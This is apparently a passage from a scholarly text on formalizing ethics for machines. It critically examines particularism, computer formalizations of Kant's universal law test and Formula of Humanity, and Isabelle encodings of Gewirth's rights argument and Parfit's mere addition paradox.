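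An atomist, who thinks that a given reason always counts in the same direction, can reply that these descriptions are incomplete. Perhaps the real reason is having borrowed the book from its *rightful owner*, which always favours returning it. The holist will then look for a further exception, such as an owner who plans to use the book to hurt someone. Examples cannot easily settle the dispute, because the atomist can always add another condition.

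Holism allows some reasons to stay the same in every context. Dancy accepts that causing gratuitous pain to an unwilling victim may always count against an act. Cullity (2002), in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, defends a weaker view on which only some considerations vary. He points out that someone with this view cannot show that a particular consideration varies by claiming that all reasons depend on context.

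Particularism also seems to make cruelty no more morally significant than the colour of someone's shoelaces, since it lets any feature become a reason in the right context. Some particularists answer that cruelty is a *default* reason, which counts unless something interferes. McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, argue that most ways of distinguishing default reasons from others are either implausible or do not solve the problem. But the argument for particularism requires only that some reasons vary with context, and examples like the stolen book make that plausible.

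Horty's logic is a direct challenge to the second premise, because a finite set of defaults can allow a reason to change direction. For the example about fun, three are enough:

- "fun → do it"
- "humiliating → Out(the first default)"
- "fun and humiliating → don't do it"

Representing Dancy's stolen book example takes only a default that, when the lender stole the book, excludes borrowing as a reason to return it. Excluding the reason in this way, called undercutting, fits the example better than adding a stronger opposing reason, because Dancy holds that borrowing is no longer a reason at all. Parent adds that contrary-to-duty obligations are another source of holism. In Chisholm's example, the man's duty to help his neighbours is a reason to tell them he is coming, but not once it is settled that he will not go.

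Holism therefore does not imply that principles are impossible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* mentions another argument for principles, based on supervenience. If an act is wrong, any act with exactly the same natural properties is also wrong, so it is a true principle that acts with those properties are wrong. But such a principle might be infinitely long and apply to only one actual case, so the argument does not show that a *finite* set of principles would be enough.

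A particularist can instead support the second premise with John McDowell's claim in "Virtue and Reason" (1979) that a virtuous person's moral outlook is uncodifiable, meaning that however carefully someone writes down the rules, applying them mechanically will sometimes give the wrong answer. The three defaults in the example about fun, for instance, would wrongly forbid friends from humiliating each other at a party in a way that everyone enjoys. A fourth default could allow for consent, but consent under social pressure would require a fifth. Horty's logic can accommodate each exception once someone has noticed it, but it does not show that the list of exceptions ever ends.

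The same difficulty affects priorities. Ranking rescue above promises gives the wrong verdict when the cyclist has only grazed his knee. Defaults about priorities can correct this, but they may also conflict and need their own ranking. At some point someone has to either fix the ranking, which a new case may show to be wrong, or use judgement.

A generalist can answer that applying rules may not need the judgement that writing them did. MedEthEx, for example, learned from earlier cases and could then apply what it had learned to new ones. This is a good answer for a narrow task such as reminding patients to take their medication, where the relevant features are few and familiar. It is less convincing for morality as a whole, because a new case may depend on a feature that nobody considered when writing the rules.

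Default logic can reveal some cases where the rules are incomplete. If two defaults conflict and neither ranks higher, there is more than one proper scenario, and a program can refer the decision to a person. But if the ranking is wrong for the case, the program finds a single proper scenario, so it would not refer the decision to anyone.

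## Universal law: Kant's test for maxims

A list of moral rules may never be complete, because a new case can always require another exception. Immanuel Kant instead proposed a test that people can apply to any act they are considering, even if no existing rule covers it. His Formula of Universal Law (1785) requires people to act only on a maxim that they can at the same time will to become a universal law. A *maxim* is the principle a person acts on, usually of the form "I will do this act for this purpose".

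*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) illustrates the test with Karli, who wants money to travel. She considers borrowing it from her friend Jan with a promise to repay it that she does not intend to keep. She imagines a world where everyone who wants travel money makes false promises to get it. The test is whether acting on her maxim in that world would involve a contradiction, not whether she would like the world. If there would be a contradiction, she must not act on the maxim in the actual world.

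Kant's test goes further than universalisability, which requires only that similar acts have the same moral status. Someone who thinks everyone may make false promises satisfies universalisability but could still fail Kant's test.

### Three readings of "contradiction"

Philosophers disagree about what kind of contradiction Kant meant. On the *logical* reading, a maxim fails if nobody could perform the act in the imagined world. If everyone made false promises, the practice of promising would disappear, and Karli could not make any promise. Killing is different because it does not depend on a convention. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) gives the example of a mother who kills her crying children so that she can sleep. Every mother could do this, so the logical reading does not forbid it.

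The *teleological* reading assumes that rational beings have natural purposes, such as happiness. Under this reading, a maxim fails if its universal adoption would work against those purposes. The reading forbids killing, but only people who accept its assumption have a reason to adopt it.

On the *practical* reading, which the philosophers Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard defend, a maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve its purpose. Karli's promise would be useless because Jan would not believe it. The mother's maxim fails too, because if all mothers killed noisy children, her own mother might have killed her. Singh and Olson both formalise this reading.

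The practical reading has gaps of its own. It does not rule out revenge killing by a man who does not mind dying afterwards, because he could achieve his purpose even if everyone did the same. It also seems to forbid some harmless acts. Anna's plan to shop early on Tuesdays to avoid the crowds, for example, would fail if everyone who dislikes crowds adopted it.

### What a Kantian machine would need

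In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2006), Powers considered three views of how the test works, each of which requires something different of a machine.

On the first view, the test checks only whether a maxim is consistent. The machine needs a standard form for maxims so that it can classify each one as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. Dyoub and colleagues, summarising Powers's work, explain that deontic logic suits this task. But "I will make a false promise to get money" is not contradictory by itself. A machine that checked only the maxim would reject little more than plans to both do something and not do it.

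The second view adds commonsense knowledge, such as the fact that people stop trusting promises when most borrowers break them. Since such generalisations have exceptions, Powers suggested using Reiter's default logic. On the third view, a new maxim can contradict those the machine already has. Adding a maxim is then like revising a set of beliefs, but how a machine would do this remained unclear.

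Powers did not implement any of these ideas. Twelve years later, Bentzen and Lindner (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, still regarded formalising the universal law test as an open problem.

### Singh's axiom in Isabelle

Singh represented a maxim as a triple (C, A, G) of circumstances, act and goal. C and G are propositions, which in HOL are functions from worlds to truth values. A is a function from people to propositions, so "makes a false promise" applied to Karli gives "Karli makes a false promise". Three definitions follow:

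- A person s *wills* the maxim if s does the act whenever the circumstances hold: C → A s.
- The maxim is *effective* for s if the goal comes about exactly when s wills the maxim.
- The maxim is *not universalisable* for s if it is not effective for s when everyone wills it.

Singh then added Kant's principle as an axiom:

∀M∀s(WellFormed M s → (NotUniversalisable M s → Prohibited M s))

The variable M ranges over all maxims, and the parts of a maxim are functions, so the axiom needs higher-order logic. The formalisation adds about 100 lines to an existing embedding of the Carmo–Jones logic of conditional obligation. Nitpick found a counterexample to the axiom in the original logic, so the axiom does not follow from that logic. It then found a model of the logic with the axiom added, so the two are consistent.

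Singh applied the system to two problems from the literature on Kant. The first is why lying is wrong but joking is not. Singh defined a lie as a deliberate falsehood whose goal requires someone to believe it, and assumed that if everyone utters a given falsehood, nobody believes it. From these premises, Isabelle proved that lying is prohibited. A joke does not need anyone to believe it, and Isabelle proved that joking is permissible.

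In the second problem, a murderer comes to the door and asks whether his intended victim is at home. Critics of Kant object that his test would forbid a lie to protect her, because murderers would not believe such lies if everyone told them. Korsgaard replies that the murderer hides his intentions and assumes that you do not know them, so he would still believe you. Isabelle again returned a proof that the lie is permissible.

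Singh also wrote eight tests based on Kant scholarship and moral intuition. They require, for example, that obligations never contradict each other, that the system evaluate maxims and not just acts, and that it be able to prohibit both conventional acts like promising and natural acts like killing. Singh's version passed all eight. Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalisation, under which an act permissible for one person is permissible for everyone, passed two. The Carmo–Jones logic without any Kantian axiom passed none.

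This comparison is weak evidence for the system. One of the two alternatives was only a control with no Kantian principle, and Singh developed her own version using the tests as a guide. More importantly, none of the tests checks that a harmless maxim is permissible.

### A flaw in the definition of a well-formed maxim

Such a test could have revealed a problem with the condition WellFormed. Singh introduced it to exclude maxims like "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", after finding that the axiom was inconsistent without it. The printed condition is

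∀w(¬(C w → G w) ∧ ¬(C w → A s w))

An "if … then" statement is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false. For a maxim to be well formed, the circumstances must therefore hold in every world, while the person never does the act and never achieves the goal. This means the person does not will the maxim in any world, so there is no world where everyone wills it. Any claim about what happens when everyone wills it is then trivially true, including the claim that it is not effective. The axiom therefore prohibits every well-formed maxim, including harmless ones.

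The proofs about the joke and the murderer both assume that the relevant maxim is well formed, so the axiom prohibits the joke and the lie too. If nothing is both prohibited and permissible, the assumptions in each proof are inconsistent, and any conclusion follows from them. The proof about the murderer uses only two of its six assumptions, neither of which is about the lie: that the *murderer's* maxim is well formed, and that there is a murderer at the door in every world. Nitpick's model shows that the axiom is consistent, but not that these further assumptions are consistent with it.

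A natural repair is to require only that the circumstances do not *guarantee* the act or the goal, so that each "if … then" statement is false in at least one world. The argument against lying then works as intended, but the proofs of permissibility no longer work, because the axiom gives a condition for prohibition and none for permission. For the joke, the tools could at most find a countermodel to the claim that joking is prohibited.

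### Olson's logic of willing

Olson's system is the Formula of the Universal Law Logic, or FULL. It is a many-sorted modal logic, which means that it has separate variables for agents, actions and other objects, along with operators for notions such as willing. Four expressions are central:

| Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Does(a, b) | agent a does action b |
| Wills(a, φ) | agent a wills that φ be true |
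| Causes(φ, ψ) | doing or omitting an action, φ, causes ψ |
| For(φ, ψ) | the maxim of doing or omitting an action, φ, for the purpose ψ |

The rules for these expressions describe a rational agent:

- If φ causes ψ and φ is true, then ψ is true.
- Nobody wills both φ and ¬φ.
- If φ implies ψ, anyone who wills φ also wills ψ.
- Willing anything requires certain facts, such as being alive.
- Anyone who acts on a maxim does the act and wills the purpose, and the act causes the purpose.

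Karli's maxim is

For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))

To turn it into a universal law, Olson replaces the names with variables. "Every" governs the agent and anyone or anything named in the purpose, and "some" governs whatever else the act mentions. The result is

∀a(Wills(a, HasTravelMoney(a)) → ∃b Does(a, falsePromise(b)))

Under the universal law, everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone. Karli's maxim is permissible if and only if her willing both the maxim and this law, together with the facts, does not lead to a contradiction.

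The proof that it is impermissible uses three premises about the world. Someone besides Karli wills to have travel money. A promise to repay brings in money only if the other person believes it. People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Karli wills the universal law. Someone else wants travel money, so she wills a world where someone makes a false promise.
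2. She therefore wills that nobody believe promises to repay.
3. It follows that she wills that her own promise *not* cause her to have money.
4. By willing her maxim, she also wills that her promise *does* cause her to have money.
5. Nobody can will both, so the maxim is impermissible.

In the second case, Karli considers murdering Jan, a rival candidate, to get a job and keep it securely. Olson assumes that someone wants to be hired over Karli, and that murder secures a job only for someone who is not murdered. Under the universal law, someone murders Karli, so murdering Jan does not secure the job for her.

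In the third case, Karli plans never to help anyone so that she has time for leisure. The premises are that everyone wants leisure and that nobody stays alive without help. Under the universal law nobody helps anybody, so Karli wills a world where she is not alive, but willing anything requires being alive. Olson treats this as a different kind of contradiction from the first two, which creates a looser duty to help some people at some times.

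Because purposes are part of a maxim, FULL can also treat identical acts differently. Olson contrasts stabbing Jan with cutting into her during a life-saving operation to which she has consented. Olson argues that the surgeon's maxim is permissible because surgery would still save lives if every surgeon acted on it.

The two systems differ in what they can express:

| | Singh | Olson |
|---|---|---|
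| Parts of a maxim | circumstances, act, goal | act, purpose |
| What variables range over | people, worlds and maxims | agents, actions and other objects |
| Willing | doing the act whenever the circumstances hold | having a state of affairs as one's aim |
| Link between act and goal | the goal comes about exactly when the agent wills the maxim | the act causes the goal |
| Proofs | in Isabelle | by hand |

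Singh can state Kant's principle as a single formula about all maxims and use Nitpick to look for exceptions, whereas Olson has to apply a rule to one maxim at a time. However, FULL can describe someone who wills an outcome but fails to achieve it, and it doesn't reduce causation to two things always occurring together.

A shallow embedding could not fully reproduce FULL in HOL. Olson's universal law step replaces names in a written formula, and a shallow embedding does not record how a formula is written. Singh does not need this step because she already treats an act as a function from people to propositions, which she can apply to everyone. Permissibility in FULL also depends on what *cannot* be derived. The usual way to show that something cannot be derived is to find a model, but Olson gives proof rules for FULL without an account of its models. The claim that the surgeon's maxim passes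 is therefore unproven.

### The premises behind the verdicts

The verdicts depend heavily on Olson's premises, which are not moral claims. In the first case, Olson assumes that people believe promises only if *nobody* makes a false one, so a single false promise, including Karli's own, destroys all trust. If Karli acts on her maxim, she makes a false promise, Jan does not believe her, and she gets no money. But acting on the maxim requires that the promise cause her to get the money. This contradiction arises without universalising the maxim, so the proof does not show that the universal law is what makes the promise wrong.

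A more realistic premise would be that trust disappears when *most* promises to repay are false. Olson acknowledges, citing Powers, that promising survives occasional breaches, and plans to add quantifiers like "most". HOL can already define "most" by quantifying over functions. Most promises are false if no function pairs each false promise with a different honest one. With this premise, however, the verdict depends on how many people want travel money. If few did, people would keep lending despite the false promises, and Karli's maxim would pass.

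The universal law contributes more to the proofs in the other two cases. Still, the proof in the murder case assumes that there is a rival who wants to be hired over Karli. Olson justifies this premise by saying Karli can never be certain there is no such person. That supports the claim that there *may* be a rival, which is weaker than the premise the proof uses.

In FULL, an act is obligatory for a purpose if omitting it for that purpose is impermissible. In the third case, Olson therefore derives that Karli must help someone *in order to have time for leisure*, which is not the reason Kant had in mind. Helping also takes up free time. If it does not cause leisure, the maxim of helping for the sake of leisure is itself contradictory, and FULL makes helping for that purpose both obligatory and impermissible.

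### Willing everything that follows

In all three proofs, Karli wills whatever follows from what she wills. Modal logics often have a similar rule, but it applies only when "if φ, then ψ" is a theorem. Even this restricted rule implies that anyone who wills to post a letter also wills to post it or burn it, the same odd result as in SDL.

Olson's proofs apply the rule to ordinary facts too, such as the premises about trust. Suppose Jan has a broken leg. An "if … then" statement is true whenever its second part is true, so "if Karli has travel money, Jan has a broken leg" is true. So if Karli wills to have travel money, Karli also wills that Jan have a broken leg. By the same reasoning, anyone who wills anything wills every fact.

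The rule also makes it impossible to will a change. If Jan's leg is broken and a surgeon wills that it not be, the rule implies that the surgeon also wills that it be broken, and nobody can will both. The surgeon's maxim is then impermissible, whatever would happen if everyone adopted it. Karli's plan to get travel money by honest work is also impermissible if the facts include that she has no travel money. Adding times to FULL would help, because "broken now" does not contradict "healed next month". But the rule would still imply that Karli wills that Jan's leg be broken now.

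Restricting the rule to theorems would remove these results, but it would also block the proof about false promising, because its premises about trust are not theorems. One could add separate assumptions about which facts hold in the imagined world, but someone would have to choose them, keeping how trust works and that other people want money while leaving out Jan's leg. The rule also makes people will every effect they foresee, which conflicts with the doctrine of double effect, since that doctrine distinguishes intended effects from foreseen ones.

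### Tailored maxims

A person can also try to escape the test by making a maxim very specific. Singh's example is "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money". If everyone adopted it, only people named John Doe would lie. People would still trust each other and the lies would work, so the maxim passes.

As it stands, Singh's formalisation does not reproduce this example, because the circumstances C are a proposition about the world and do not vary from person to person. If the liar's name is John Doe, then C is true, and "everyone wills the maxim" means that everyone lies, whatever their names are. The maxim therefore fails, but only because the formula misrepresents what it would mean for others to adopt it. Making C depend on the person, as A already does, would correct this and let the tailored maxim pass.

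Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims partly to avoid this problem, and the universal law step replaces proper names. But a purpose can be specific without containing a name. Suppose Karli wants money for a trip to photograph lighthouses in fog, and nobody else wants money for that purpose. The universal law then applies only to her. With the more realistic premise about trust, no contradiction follows, so she is allowed to make her false promise.

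Tailoring can also make a harmless maxim fail. Some critics of Kant worry that the maxim "When I am a man, I will marry a man", adopted to share one's life with him, fails the test because reproduction would stop if all men did this. Kantians often reply that the right maxim begins "When I love a man", and that everyone could adopt it. Singh notes that finding the right formulation requires social knowledge, in this case that people generally marry for love.

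One remedy is to allow only morally relevant circumstances, but then someone has to define the predicate Relevant from the formula for universalisability. Diekmann (2023) models Kant's principle in Isabelle in *Einführung in Mathematische Modellierung mit Isabelle/HOL am Beispiel Philosophie*. Its *Theory SchleierNichtwissen* instead defines well-formed maxims using John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it. Someone who did not know their own name would have no reason to favour people named John Doe.

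The description of the act also matters. Olson points out that "Karli destroys a collection of cells" is a true description of Karli murdering Jan, and that a maxim containing it might pass. Olson acknowledges that choosing the right description probably requires moral judgement. A machine using either system would therefore depend on the person or program that writes its maxims.

### Treating people as ends

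Bentzen and Lindner formalised a different version of Kant's principle, the Formula of Humanity, which forbids treating anyone merely as a means. Their model lists the possible actions, what each would cause, the agent's goals, and who is affected for better or worse. The agent treats a person as an end if at least one goal affects that person positively and none affects them negatively. On one of their two definitions, the agent treats a person as a means if something that helps bring about a goal affects that person. An action is permissible if everyone treated as a means is also treated as an end.

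The principle against treating people merely as means forbids a false promise without requiring an imagined world or a premise about trust. If Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice and his goal is to keep the money forever, he uses her for a goal that harms her. The principle also forbids some acts that harm nobody. If Bob gives Alice flowers only because her delight will please Celia, he treats Alice merely as a means. The gift becomes permissible if his goals also include Alice's happiness, so here too the verdict depends on how the agent's goals are described.

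The principle is demanding, since a taxi passenger has to count the driver's earnings among their own goals. Bentzen and Lindner implemented it in Python, but they could not represent Kant's example of a person who wrongly neglects his talents, because laziness and hard work both serve goals that benefit him.

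## Rights and comparative value: two moral arguments checked by computer

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive morality from the fact that a person acts for some purpose, a starting point that leaves less room for choice than a maxim does. In *Reason and Morality* (1978) he argued that anyone who acts must accept that every agent has rights to freedom and well-being, or else contradict themselves. He called this conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency.

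### From acting to having rights

In outline, Anna reasons as follows:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose E, so I am an agent.
2. E is good, in the sense that I value it enough to act for it.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. I therefore have a right to them, so others ought not to interfere with them.
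6. Every agent therefore has a right to freedom and well-being.

Step 2 uses "good" in a weak sense that lets Anna value a purpose while thinking it wrong. Well-being covers what she needs in order to act, such as life, health and some peace of mind. In *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights*, Beyleveld (2011) regards the early part of the argument, about what Anna needs for her own purposes, as the least controversial. Sceptics usually attack step 5, where her need becomes a duty for other people, or step 6, where she must grant them the same rights.

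### Gewirth's argument in Isabelle

In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) encoded the argument on top of the Carmo–Jones logic of conditional obligation. Because Anna reasons in the first person, they represented the word "I" using the philosopher David Kaplan's logic for words whose reference depends on the speaker's situation. In this logic, "I am here now" is true whenever anyone says it, but it is not a necessary truth, since the speaker could have been somewhere else.

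In the encoding, a *standpoint* consists of a speaker and the world that speaker is in. (Kaplan calls this a "context of use" and also includes a place and a time.) A sentence is a function that takes a standpoint and a world and returns true or false. It is *a priori* if, for every standpoint, it is true in that standpoint's world. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller use this notion to express Gewirth's claim that agents must accept each step of his argument simply because they understand what acting is.

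Purposes have the same type as sentences, so acting for a purpose resembles wanting a sentence to be true. An agent is anyone who acts for some purpose:

Agent a means ∃E (Acts a E)

Since E ranges over functions, the definition needs higher-order logic. A right is an obligation of non-interference:

Right a p means O(∀b ¬(Interferes b (p a)))

Here p is a property, such as having freedom and well-being (FWB), and O stands for ideal obligation in the Carmo–Jones sense. In the premises below, ◇φ means that φ holds in some world that is or once was open, and Can φ means that φ holds in some world that is still open.

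| Premise | Formula | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Agents value their purposes | Acts a E → Good a E | Gewirth |
| They value what those purposes need | (Good a E ∧ Needs a p E) → Good a (p a) | Gewirth |
| Every purpose needs freedom and well-being | Needs a FWB E | Gewirth |
| One can have or lack them | ◇(FWB a) ∧ ◇¬(FWB a) | added |
| Agency is essential | Agent a → Apriori(Agent a) | added |
| Seek the good | ◇φ → O(φ/Apriori(Good a φ)) | added |
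| What ought to be ought to be possible | Oφ → O(Can φ) | added |
| Interference | (∃b Interferes b φ) ↔ ¬(Can φ) | added |

Isabelle checks the whole proof in under a second on an ordinary laptop, and Nitpick finds a model of the premises with one standpoint, one individual and two worlds. In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018) first proved a weaker conclusion, that each agent has the right from their own standpoint. In April 2019 they added a proof that every agent has it from every standpoint, so Anna must also recognise Ben's right.

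Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the gaps they found in Gewirth's reasoning as minor, but the gaps seem more significant than that. The last three added premises let Anna infer "nobody may interfere with it" from "this is good for me", and sceptics reject exactly this inference.

The premise about interference is also false as it stands. Under it, someone is successfully interfering with Anna's well-being if and only if she cannot have it. Successful interference does make her well-being impossible, but so can an illness, and the premise then implies that someone is interfering with her. It also implies that someone is interfering with 2 + 2 being 5, because that is impossible. The proof uses both directions of the premise when it replaces "Anna can have freedom and well-being" with "nobody interferes". A right in this encoding therefore amounts to an obligation that something be possible,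 without specifying who must do what for whom.

### A premise that proves too much

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller intended the "seek the good" premise to mean that *if* something possible is a priori good for Anna, it ought to be the case. In the Carmo–Jones logic, the formula is much stronger. Nothing is obligatory in an empty set of worlds, so a conditional obligation is false unless its condition holds in at least one world. The premise asserts a conditional obligation for every possible φ, so "φ is a priori good for Anna" must hold in some world for each of them. Whether something is a priori does not vary between worlds, so φ is a priori good for Anna in every world. The premise therefore implies that everything possible is a priori good for Anna and ought to be the case.

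The published proof in *Theory GewirthArgument* assumes that the speaker acts for a purpose and derives that the purpose is good, but no later line uses either step. The proof instead obtains a good purpose from the "seek the good" premise. The remaining lines would therefore prove that any individual, including one that never acts, has a right to freedom and well-being.

They would also prove that Anna has a right to lack freedom and well-being. She could lack them, so by the same premise she ought to lack them, and the rest of the proof derives the right from that obligation. Nitpick's model could not reveal the problem, because conflicting obligations are consistent in the Carmo–Jones logic.

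An ordinary "if … then" repairs the premise:

(Apriori(Good a φ) ∧ ◇φ) → O(φ/⊤)

The proof now has to use the fact that Anna acts. Acting makes her an agent, and because agency is essential, she is an agent from every standpoint. From each standpoint, she acts for some purpose and values both that purpose and the freedom and well-being it needs. Freedom and well-being are therefore a priori good for her, and the rest of the proof works as before. The unwanted right no longer follows. In a model with two worlds, where Anna is free and well in the better one, all the repaired premises are true but the right does not hold.

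The repaired argument relies heavily on the premise that agency is essential, which is hard to believe in this form. An agent is someone who acts for a purpose, so the premise implies that if Anna acts for a purpose from one standpoint, she also does so from a standpoint in a world where she is in a coma. Gewirth's term "prospective purposive agent" also covers people who will act later, and a better encoding would need to include them.

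### From "I need this" to "others owe me this"

Gewirth thought that anyone who denied step 5 would contradict themselves. Gewirth, in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, sets out the reasoning in a reply to the philosopher Martin Golding. In Anna's case it runs as follows:

1. Anna accepts that she must have freedom and well-being.
2. Suppose she denies that she has a right to them.
3. She then has to deny that other people ought to refrain from interfering.
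4. She therefore has to accept that others may interfere.
5. It follows that she may lack freedom and well-being, which contradicts line 1.

Golding objected that the "must" in line 1 expresses a practical need, while the "may" in line 5 expresses moral permission, so the two lines do not contradict each other. Gewirth answered that both words are *prudential*, meaning they rest on Anna's own purposes. On his view, her right is also prudential at this stage and becomes moral only when she extends it to others.

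This answer restores the contradiction but makes the right much weaker. Suppose Anna and Ben are in the sea with one lifebelt. Anna's purposes require that Ben not take it, and in that sense she has to deny that he may take it. But this is only a fact about her purposes, and it gives Ben no reason to refrain. If "Ben may take it" instead means that Ben has no reason to refrain, Anna can accept it and still need the lifebelt herself.

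Golding also pointed out that an amoralist could avoid both claiming and denying rights. Gewirth replied that even an amoralist whose life is in danger must think "I ought to do what will save me". From this Gewirth infers "I ought to be free to do it", and then "others ought not to stop me". These two inferences correspond closely to the premises about possibility and interference that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added. The lifebelt case is a problem for the inferences too, since the first "ought" gives Anna a reason to act and the last is supposed to bind Ben.

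Beyleveld's *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?* attributes the best-known form of the objection to Bernard Williams. Anna's reason for protecting her agency is that she needs it. To be consistent, she must accept that Ben has the same kind of reason to protect his agency, but this doesn't give her a reason to protect it for him.

Beyleveld replies that Williams has mistaken the premise. Anna infers Ben's rights from the fact that she cannot deny having rights herself without misunderstanding what it is to be an agent, not from her own need. If she thought she had rights because of some further feature, such as her talent, she would have to accept that she would have no rights without it, which no agent can accept. She must therefore hold that being an agent is enough to have rights, and that Ben, who is also an agent, has them too.

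If step 5 is sound, this is a good argument against basing the rights on talent, race or merit. It is less effective against someone who says the relevant feature is being *this* particular agent, Anna. Beyleveld answers that Anna cannot understand herself as a particular agent without understanding what an agent is in general. That seems right, but having this general concept does not show that her reason for protecting her own agency extends to everyone else's. *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024) defends the stronger claim that prudence itself requires people to identify with the role of an agent in general. That would supply the missing step, but critics who think of prudence as concern for one's own purposes are unlikely to accept it.

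Beyleveld also has a separate argument for step 5. If Anna decided to treat Ben's needs exactly as she treats her own, she would have to grant him rights, so her attitude to her own needs must already amount to claiming rights. But Anna accepts that *she* ought to protect her own needs. Treating Ben's needs the same way means that she ought to protect his too, which gives her duties to Ben without giving him any to her.

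The Isabelle proof cannot settle this dispute because its obligation operator, O, does not record whose purposes an obligation rests on. If each person had a separate operator, the premises would show that nobody ought to interfere with Anna given her purposes, and that nobody ought to interfere with Ben given his. They would not show that Anna's purposes require her to leave Ben alone. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller rightly observe that the step from "I" to "every agent" is purely logical in their proof. The step is easy because the premises already apply to everyone, from every standpoint, under a single O.

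This matters for a proposal by András Kornai, which Fuenmayor and Benzmüller discuss. Kornai suggests that Gewirth's principle could restrain a highly capable AI, because a machine that recognised itself and humans as agents would have to respect human rights or contradict itself. If the critics are right about step 5, such a machine could reason without error and still conclude only that its own agency needs protection.

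### Parfit's mere addition argument

Another encoding concerns comparisons of value between populations. The philosopher Derek Parfit noticed that if more total well-being is always better, a huge population of people whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one of very happy people. Ten billion people with a well-being of 100 each have a total of 1,000 billion, while two trillion people with a well-being of 1 have twice as much. Parfit called this the *repugnant conclusion*. Rejecting total utilitarianism is not enough to avoid it, because a different argument leads there in small steps, each of which seems plausible. The first step compares three populations:

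| Population | Members | Average well-being |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion people at 100 | 100 |
| A+ | the same people, plus 10 billion more at 60 | 80 |
| B | 20 billion people at 85 | 85 |

Three judgements about them are attractive:

- **Quality:** A is strictly better than B.
- **Addition:** A+ is at least as good as A, since adding people whose lives are worth living does not make things worse.
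- **Equality:** B is strictly better than A+, since it has a higher total, a higher average and no inequality.

If "at least as good as" is transitive, Addition and Equality imply that B is better than A, which contradicts Quality. Someone who gives up Quality can repeat the reasoning to get from B to a larger and less happy population C, and eventually to the repugnant conclusion. Larry Temkin and others have replied that "better than" is not transitive.

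Parent and Benzmüller tested this reply in Isabelle using system E. They treated A, A+ and B as propositions and defined comparisons between them by what is permitted when the choice is limited to two. "A is at least as good as B" becomes P(A/A∨B): given A or B, A is permitted, which means that some of the best worlds are A-worlds. "Strictly better" adds that B is forbidden. The premises are then

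Quality: P(A/A∨B) ∧ O(¬B/A∨B)

Addition: P(A+/A∨A+)

Equality: P(B/A+∨B) ∧ O(¬A+/A+∨B)

### Weakening transitivity

This encoding has two betterness relations, one between worlds and one between populations, and the second depends on the first. Parent and Benzmüller asked what happens if the relation between worlds satisfies only part of transitivity. They considered three weaker conditions:

- *Quasi-transitivity* makes "strictly better" transitive but allows "equally good" not to be. Three worlds x, y and z might be such that x and y are equally good, y and z are equally good, but x is better than z.
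- An *interval order* is suited to differences too small to notice. One can picture each world as covering a range of values, with one world strictly better than another only if its whole range is higher. Formally, every world is at least as good as itself, and if x ≥ y and u ≥ v, then x ≥ v or u ≥ y.
- *Acyclicity* rules out only cycles of strictly better steps.

They combined each condition with three truth conditions for obligation: system E's usual one, where a best world is at least as good as all the others, the variant where no other world is better, and David Lewis's. The entries show whether the three premises can be true together:

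| Condition on worlds | At least as good as all | None better | Lewis |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | yes | yes | yes |
| acyclicity | yes | yes | yes |
| quasi-transitivity | yes | not with finitely many worlds | yes |
| interval order | no | no | no |
| transitivity | no | not with finitely many worlds | no |
| transitivity, all worlds comparable | no | no | no |

The premises are consistent with acyclicity. Suppose that each population corresponds to one world, A is better than B, B is better than A+, and A+ and A are equally good. Acyclicity allows this cycle because the step between A+ and A is not strict.

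Quasi-transitivity is a more doubtful solution. It fails with one world for each population, because A is better than B and B is better than A+, so A is better than A+, contrary to Addition. The premises can hold together only if some population covers several worlds. For example, suppose A covers two worlds, one as good as the B-world and one that cannot be compared with it. Suppose also that the B-world is better than the A+-world, and that the A+-world is as good as both A-worlds. All three premises are then true under the usual definition of "best". But Quality is true only because the B-world is not at least as good as the second A-world. Neither A-world is better than the B-world, and few people who judge that A is better than B mean anything like this. An interval order makes all worlds comparable, so it rules out this model.

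It is also unclear how far these solutions differ from Temkin's. However worlds are ranked, someone who accepts all three premises believes that B is at least as good as A+, that A+ is at least as good as A, and that B is *not* at least as good as A. Transitivity therefore fails for populations, which is where Temkin wanted to give it up. Parent and Benzmüller call their approach less extreme because it keeps more of the structure among worlds, but someone who finds intransitive comparisons of populations irrational has no reason to prefer it.

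### The role of infinitely many worlds

Under the "none better" definition, even full transitivity is compatible with the premises if there are infinitely many worlds. Parent and Benzmüller's explanation runs as follows:

1. By Addition, there is an A+-world x with no better A-world or A+-world.
2. By Equality, x is not among the best worlds where A+ or B holds, so some world y is better than x. Given how x was chosen, y must be a B-world.
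3. By Quality, no B-world is among the best where A or B holds, so some world z is better than y.
4. By transitivity, z is also better than x, so z must be a B-world too.
5. The same reasoning applied to z gives a still better B-world, and so on without end.

With finitely many worlds, this sequence would eventually return to an earlier world, which transitivity does not allow. The argument uses only the transitivity of "strictly better", so it also applies to quasi-transitivity. Parent and Benzmüller overlook this exception when they write in their summary of results that quasi-transitivity works under every truth condition.

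An endless series of better B-worlds is an unattractive solution because all of them contain the same number of people at the same level of well-being, so something else would have to keep improving forever. Parent and Benzmüller also object that the "none better" definition makes everything obligatory when there are no best worlds.

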